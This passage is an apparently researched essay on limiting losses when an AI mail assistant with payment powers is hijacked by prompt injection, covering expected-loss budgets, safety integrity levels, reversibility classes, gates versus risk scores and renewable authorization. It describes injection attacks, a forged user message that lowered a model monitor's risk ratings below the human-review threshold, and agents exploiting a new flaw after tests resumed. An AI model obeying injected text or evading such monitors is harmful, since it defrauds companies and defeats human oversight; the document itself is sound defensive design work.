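Suppose the assistant reads two malicious messages a day and obeys 0.5% of them, so it is hijacked an average of 3.65 times a year. Suppose also that the attackers have got their own account onto the supplier list, so the list no longer stops them. Automatic payment saves the company $40,000 of staff time a year, and the company has decided it can lose up to $25,000 a year to false payments.

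| Arrangement | Hijacks a year | Loss per hijack | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, one $50,000 payment per hijack | 3.65 | $50,000 | $182,500 |
| Limit of $500, one payment per hijack | 3.65 | $500 | $1,825 |
| The same limit, 100 times as many attacks | 365 | $500 | $182,500 |

Without a limit, the loss is $182,500, about seven times the budget. A $500 limit, with larger invoices going to a clerk, brings the loss well within the budget. But it would return to $182,500 if attackers sent 100 times as many messages, or if a better attack raised the success rate from 0.5% to 50%.

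The number of attacks also depends on how much an attack can earn. At a 0.5% success rate and $50,000 per success, each malicious email is worth $250 on average to its sender and costs almost nothing to send. The number of attacks would probably rise above two a day once criminals learned how much the assistant could pay. The $500 limit reduces the average value of an email to $2.50. That might discourage an attacker who researches each target, but not one who sends the same text to thousands of companies.

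The $1,825 figure also assumes that a hijacked assistant stops after one payment, when it could pay $500 a hundred times. The company therefore adds a total limit of $2,000 a day, and a clerk checks payments against invoices often enough to find any false one within three days. A single hijack can then cost at most $6,000, whatever the failure rate. The $2,000 limit should apply to any 24-hour period, because if it applied to calendar days, a hijack that began just before midnight could use four daily allowances in three days.

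This limits the loss from one hijack but not the total over a year. At 3.65 hijacks a year, the worst-case loss averages $21,900, which is within the budget. If the assistant were hijacked every day and nobody reacted, the loss could reach $730,000. So the company should switch payments off when the clerk finds a false one, and switch them on again only after fixing the cause. If it also leaves them off for the rest of the year after a fourth incident, the yearly loss can't exceed $24,000. That limit depends on the payment program and the clerk, but no longer on the model or the number of attacks.

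### Failure targets in safety engineering

Safety engineers have used similar calculations for decades. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety systems, such as a circuit that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Each occasion on which the system has to act is a *demand*. The standard defines four *safety integrity levels* according to how often the system may fail dangerously. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives these ranges:

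| Level | Probability of dangerous failure per demand | Factor by which the system reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

These ranges are for systems that rarely have to act. For systems in continuous use, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour, and level 4 requires fewer than one per 100 million hours. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, contrasts this with the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for. The units differ, but they can be roughly converted. A system that made one decision a second with 99% accuracy would make 36 errors an hour. To reach level 4, fewer than one in 3.6 billion of those errors could be dangerous.

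Engineers often choose the level by *layer-of-protection analysis*, a method from the chemical industry. They take one cause and one consequence, estimate how often the cause occurs, and multiply that rate by the failure probability of each layer. Suppose a plant's cooling fails once in 10 years, the operator misses the alarm one time in 10, and the relief valve sticks one time in 100. An explosion then happens once in 10,000 years. If the company tolerates only one explosion in 100,000 years, it needs another layer that fails no more than one time in 10, which is level 1.

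The expected-loss rule has the same structure, and some of the engineers' habits are worth copying. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that the integrity levels tie both the tolerated failure probability and the rigour of development to the harm a failure would do. Engineers also examine one cause and one consequence at a time, which suits an agent because a false payment and a leaked contract need different protections. They count a layer only if it is independent of the others and they can test it, so a second classifier that misses the same attacks as the first would not qualify.

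Many safety systems also have a "safe mode" with fewer functions, for use when conditions are too uncertain. For the mail assistant, this could mean writing drafts without sending anything or making payments.

### When someone chooses the demands

A probability of failure on demand assumes an *operational profile*, which *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines as the distribution of inputs that a system is expected to receive in use. The paper notes that reliability can be studied in a benign environment, whereas security requires analysing a malicious actor. Finding out when a tank's relief valve sticks doesn't raise the pressure in the tank, but an attacker who finds inputs that the model fails to refuse changes the profile by sending them, and sends more of them when doing so is profitable.

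A buyer learns little about a model from an integrity level that changes with the attacker. In Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 5, Gray Swan's earlier attacker succeeded 0.3% of the time, which would put the model in the range for level 2. The stronger attacker succeeded 19.47% of the time, and at that rate the model would not reach level 1.

Language models would be hard to fit into the standard even without attackers. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that engineers judge hardware by measuring its random failures, but usually judge software by how rigorously its developers worked. Neither method is enough for a machine-learning model. Its failures don't come from wear, and careful development doesn't determine its behaviour, because developers design how the model learns but not what it learns.

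The payment program, by contrast, is ordinary software with a few rules, so rigorous development and testing can provide good evidence that it works. A company that wants something like an integrity level for its payments should seek one for the program that enforces the limits, without assuming anything about the model.

### A rule in two parts

The expected-loss rule works well for some of the assistant's actions and badly for others. This suggests a separate rule for each kind:

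- If the company can reverse an action and its total cost has a known limit, use the measured failure rate and the expected-loss rule.
- If an action is irreversible or its cost has no limit, assume that the hijack succeeds and grant only what the company could tolerate then.

A rough failure rate is good enough for reversible actions because people can discover that it is wrong before the losses grow large. Suppose a hijacked assistant moves a message to the wrong folder, and a clerk spends $20 of working time putting it back. At 3.65 hijacks a year, this costs $73. If the true rate is 100 times higher, it costs $7,300, but the losses come $20 at a time, and somebody will complain long before the year ends. If the assistant can permanently delete customer records, the company may not discover that the rate was wrong until the records are gone.

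The second rule also keeps a company from accepting the risk of an enormous loss because its estimated probability is small. No practical test could establish that a hijack is rare enough to cause a $5 million loss only once in 2,500 years. At that rate, the loss averages $2,000 a year, which looks affordable. If a hijack is 100 times more likely than the company thinks, the loss comes once in 25 years and averages $200,000 a year, and a small company might not survive the first one.

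Payments fall under the second rule because the bank may not get the money back. The company can still allow them if, with its limits in place, it could tolerate losing $6,000 to a hijack. It doesn't need to know the failure rate, because it assumes that the hijack succeeds.

For reversible work, a rate can also determine how long an agent runs before someone checks it. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) derives a limit on the number of steps. Let e be the probability that a step causes an incident, and h the probability that a step ends the run for any reason, including an incident, completion of the task or a monitor's intervention. If both stay constant, the probability of an incident within K steps is

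(e / h) × (1 − (1 − h)<sup>K</sup>).

Setting this equal to the tolerated probability ε gives the largest permissible number of steps,

K = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down.

With e at 0.01%, h at 1% and a tolerance of 0.5%, the agent may take 68 steps. If e is really 0.02%, the limit falls to 28, so the limit depends heavily on an accurate estimate of e. The paper describes the limit as conditional on constant probabilities, not as a guarantee. Prompt injection breaks that condition because the risk jumps when the agent opens the attacker's document.

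### Whether the limits really hold

The two-part rule assumes that the company knows which actions have limited costs and which it can reverse. Both are easy to get wrong.

Limits on single payments or single agents don't limit the total. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it could order, and the company could tolerate $250,000 of unrecovered losses in a day. When a supplier's price alert prompted many agents to buy at once, every order complied with its limit, but the total exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs. On average, it was 2.4 times the limit. With 1,000 agents, it was 48 times the limit.

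A shared budget kept total losses within the limit in every run. Before each purchase, the software reserved the company's estimated loss after any refunds, and it refused the purchase if the reservation would exceed the budget. A circuit breaker that stopped all purchases once observed losses reached the limit did worse. When losses were observed after a delay of 50 steps of simulated time, they reached 2.2 times the limit, because the money was spent before the breaker stopped purchases.

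The shared budget was also restrictive and allowed only 14% of the purchases in the rush. It also relies on estimates, so real losses can exceed it if a tool's description understates the possible loss or if many purchases go bad for the same reason. Still, the simulation identifies a mistake that a growing company could easily make, which is to give each assistant its own allowance. If ten mail assistants can each spend $2,000 a day, one email that hijacks them all could cost the company $20,000 a day, so they should share one allowance.

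Reversibility also needs testing, because an undo can erase a colleague's later work or fail to restore everything. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, the documented undo for a change in Git, a system that stores versions of code, restored the files but lost the record of a merge in progress.

A company can't rely on toolmakers' labels either. Waghmare and Sufi converted the makers' labels for 481 tools into their own reversibility classes, and the results differed from their draft ratings for 118 tools. For 20 tools, an agent following the makers' labels could have acted without the approval that the draft ratings required. The draft ratings also contain errors, so these counts measure how often the labels and ratings disagree more than how dangerous the labels are.

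When in doubt, the company should choose the stricter class. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, classifies each tool by the least reversible thing it can do. Iyer and Suresh Babu give borderline tools the higher of two risk levels because a label that is too high only adds a check, while one that is too low can expose a dangerous tool.

### From actions to permissions

Several proposals already match permissions to reversibility. Waghmare and Sufi suggest that an agent should act freely when an action changes nothing, and act first and notify someone afterward when it can restore the earlier state. If a further action can make up for the effects at a known cost, the agent should ask first or use an approved budget. It should always ask if recovery would be hard, and never take an irreversible action on its own authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly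 recommends standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks and permissions that adapt to the risk when the stakes are high.

These proposals rely heavily on asking a person for approval, which reduces how often harmful actions go through but doesn't limit the damage when one does. For the most harmful actions, the company should either limit the possible damage as well as require approval, or withhold the tool or data altogether.

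The table applies the two-part rule to the mail assistant.

| Action | Worst result of a hijack | Basis for the decision | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading outside mail | Hostile text reaches the model | Failure rate, if the other limits hold | Standing permission |
| Reading company files | Private data reaches a hijacked model | Assume a hijack | Only the file that the task concerns; never payroll |
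| Drafting | A misleading draft that staff can discard | Failure rate | Standing permission, with drafts kept inside the company |
| Sending a routine reply to an address on record | The customer receives a false answer | Assume a hijack | Only replies built from approved wording |
| Sending anything else | A leak or a false promise | Assume a hijack | A clerk approves each message |
| Paying | A loss of $6,000 | Assume a hijack | Listed accounts, $500 per payment, $2,000 in any 24 hours |
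| Moving mail to a recoverable folder | A clerk has to move it back | Failure rate | Standing permission, with staff review before the folder empties |
| Deleting permanently | Records are lost | Assume a hijack | No tool |

Each row applies only if the others are in force, because combining tools that are safe separately can be dangerous. For example, reading outside mail is low-risk only while the assistant can't freely send out what it finds in company files.

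Sending messages is the hardest action to limit, because software can check a payment against a maximum amount but can't check a sentence that way. A single false reply could promise a refund, admit liability or tell a customer to pay into a different account. Restricting the assistant to approved wording limits what it can say, but makes it much less useful. For messages without approved wording, the company has to depend on the clerk to catch harmful replies, and should expect the clerk to miss some.

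Even the drafting row is debatable. The two people who labelled tools for Iyer and Suresh Babu disagreed about whether creating a draft was low or medium risk. A draft is harmless if staff read it carefully before sending it, but less so if they have got used to sending drafts without checking them.

### "Trust Is Not a Score"

The expected-loss rule lets a low failure rate make up for a high loss. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, objects to basing permissions on this kind of trade-off. Many systems add up weighted risk signals and allow an action if the total is below a threshold. The absence of other warnings can then outweigh a serious one. In one vendor's introductory example, the software quarantines a message when its score reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be a request for login details scores only 0.38 if nothing else about it is suspicious, so the software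 lets it through.

Zabolotnii proposes separate *gates* instead. Each gate tests one mandatory condition, and a failed or unknown result at any gate blocks the action, however good the other results are.

To compare the two methods, Zabolotnii constructed 174 cases in which a coding agent proposed to write a file. Half were harmless. Of the other 87, a correct system would block 63 and send 24 to a person for review. Both methods used the same three detectors. With the vendor's weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and its threshold of 0.6, the score admitted 56 of the 63 cases it should have blocked and all 24 that needed review. The gates admitted none of the 63 and seven of the 24. After Zabolotnii repaired the gaps that these seven revealed, the gates admitted none.

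The score did so badly because no single detector could reach the threshold of 0.6. When Zabolotnii lowered the threshold and rearranged the weights, the score made the same decision as the gates in every case. If each detector gives only a yes or a no, and each is the only one to raise an alarm in at least one case, a simple proof shows that the two methods always agree if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. Any one alarm is then enough to block the action, as it is with the gates.

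Neither method, nor any other way of combining alarms, can catch a violation that no detector flags, and a further test exposed this limit. A model from another company, which had not seen the gates, wrote 124 new cases, 79 of which broke the rules. The gates and the adjusted score admitted the same 35. Excluding violations that the detectors were not meant to catch and two faults in the test itself, 16 of 62 got through, or 26%.

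The experiment is small and artificial, and Zabolotnii presents it as a study of mechanisms, not as evidence that gates make deployed systems safer. But it suggests that scores are a problem mainly because they let good results cancel a bad one, and less because of the arithmetic. Attackers can exploit this by influencing whatever produces the score. Zabolotnii cites a deployment in which a model rated each tool call for risk, and any call rated 3 out of 10 or higher waited for a person. A forged user message lowered the average rating of a harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7, and the rating fell below 3 in 12 of 30 runs.

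In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) argue for numerical limits on an agent's actions, because checking actions one at a time misses harm that accumulates. For example, planted text could make an agent restart a service again and again, even though the agent has permission for each restart. Their system takes fixed limits from the user's request, such as a named recipient or a maximum of three emails. It also learns from earlier tasks how many tool calls and how much text similar work normally needs, and interrupts the agent when it exceeds the level that 95% of those tasks stayed within. On the hardest of four benchmarks, the system reduced the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5% without reducing the share of tasks completed. On the other three, the attack success rate was at most 1.4%.

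The two approaches overlap, because RATION also blocks outright any action that breaks a fixed limit. Only its learned thresholds are flexible. The threshold rises by half after each interruption, so after three it is more than three times its original value. A threshold that rises this way is reasonable for noticing unusual behaviour but would be useless as a cap on payments. A language model extracts the fixed limits from the request, so it could miss one.

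The two-part rule combines parts of both positions. No test result should override the three gates: whether an action is reversible, whether its cost has a limit, and whether the account is on the list. But the company needs numbers to decide whether the daily limit should be $2,000 or $5,000, or whether a misfiled message is worth worrying about.

### After a new model, a new tool or an incident

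A permission is based on evidence about a particular system, but the system changes. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's authority should be reversible and depend on current evidence, rather than grow as a reward for maturity. *Soei* (2026) proposes a version of this for coding agents, with five levels of authority that range from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. An agent moves up when its test results meet a fixed standard and moves down automatically if they get worse, for example after a model upgrade.

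Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, add a limit that such a ladder needs. When users grant authority, they set a ceiling and list the kinds of system change that leave the grant in force. Below the ceiling, the system may reduce the agent's permissions at any time but needs evidence to extend them. Only a new decision by the user can raise the ceiling. If the system changes in a way that isn't on the list, the grant is suspended, even if the agent asks for nothing new. Zhang and Zhang prove that under these rules the agent can't exceed the ceiling if the monitor checks every action and correctly identifies its effects. They have not measured how often unlisted changes cause trouble in practice.

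The old failure rate doesn't apply to a new model, so the company should suspend any of the mail assistant's permissions that relied on that rate until it has repeated its tests. The payment limits didn't rely on the rate and can stay as they are, unless the new model is so much more capable that it might find a way around the payment program.

A new tool may not make the model easier to hijack, but it could let a hijack do more. If the company adds a tool for issuing refunds, the $6,000 maximum no longer holds unless refunds share the payment allowance. The company should work out the worst case again before switching the tool on. It should do the same when the agent gets new data, when the monitor or the logging changes, and when the agent moves to a more serious stage of a task, such as from drafting to sending. Zhang and Zhang point out that the authority a task requires can grow at that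 point even if the model and its tools stay the same.

After an incident, the company should first withdraw the permission involved and then find out which assumption failed. If a hijack cost $1,500 and the limits held, the worst-case argument was sound, and the company mainly needs a new estimate of the failure rate. If the assistant paid out $9,000, the limits failed, and the company should suspend every permission that depends on the same program. Raftari recommends resuming only after the company has repaired the cause of the failure and tested the repair with a supervised attack. Fixing only the flaw an agent used is not enough, as OpenAI found when its agents exploited a different one the day after its cybersecurity tests resumed.

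Extending a permission should take more evidence than reducing it, partly because mistakes in extending it are harder to notice. Clerks complain when overly strict permissions give them more work, but nothing seems wrong with overly generous ones until an attacker exploits them.

If the assistant reads two malicious messages a day, a year without a hijack gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.4% on the failure rate. That bound holds only if the messages are independent and attackers don't improve. To support a rate below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 malicious messages without a failure, which would take about four years. But one hijack can be enough to discredit a low estimate. If the true rate were 0.01%, the chance of any hijack among the first month's 60 malicious messages would be only 0.6%.

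Evidence from ordinary use is also easy to manipulate. An attacker who controls a supplier's account could send correct invoices for months, wait for the company to raise the limit, and then send a false one. Zhang and Zhang warn that if an agent can produce the evidence for its own promotion, relying on that evidence may improve reliability or expected exposure but doesn't lower the upper limit on what an attacker could do. So before raising the daily limit from $2,000 to $5,000, the company should have outside testers attack the assistant and then consider whether it could afford to lose $15,000.
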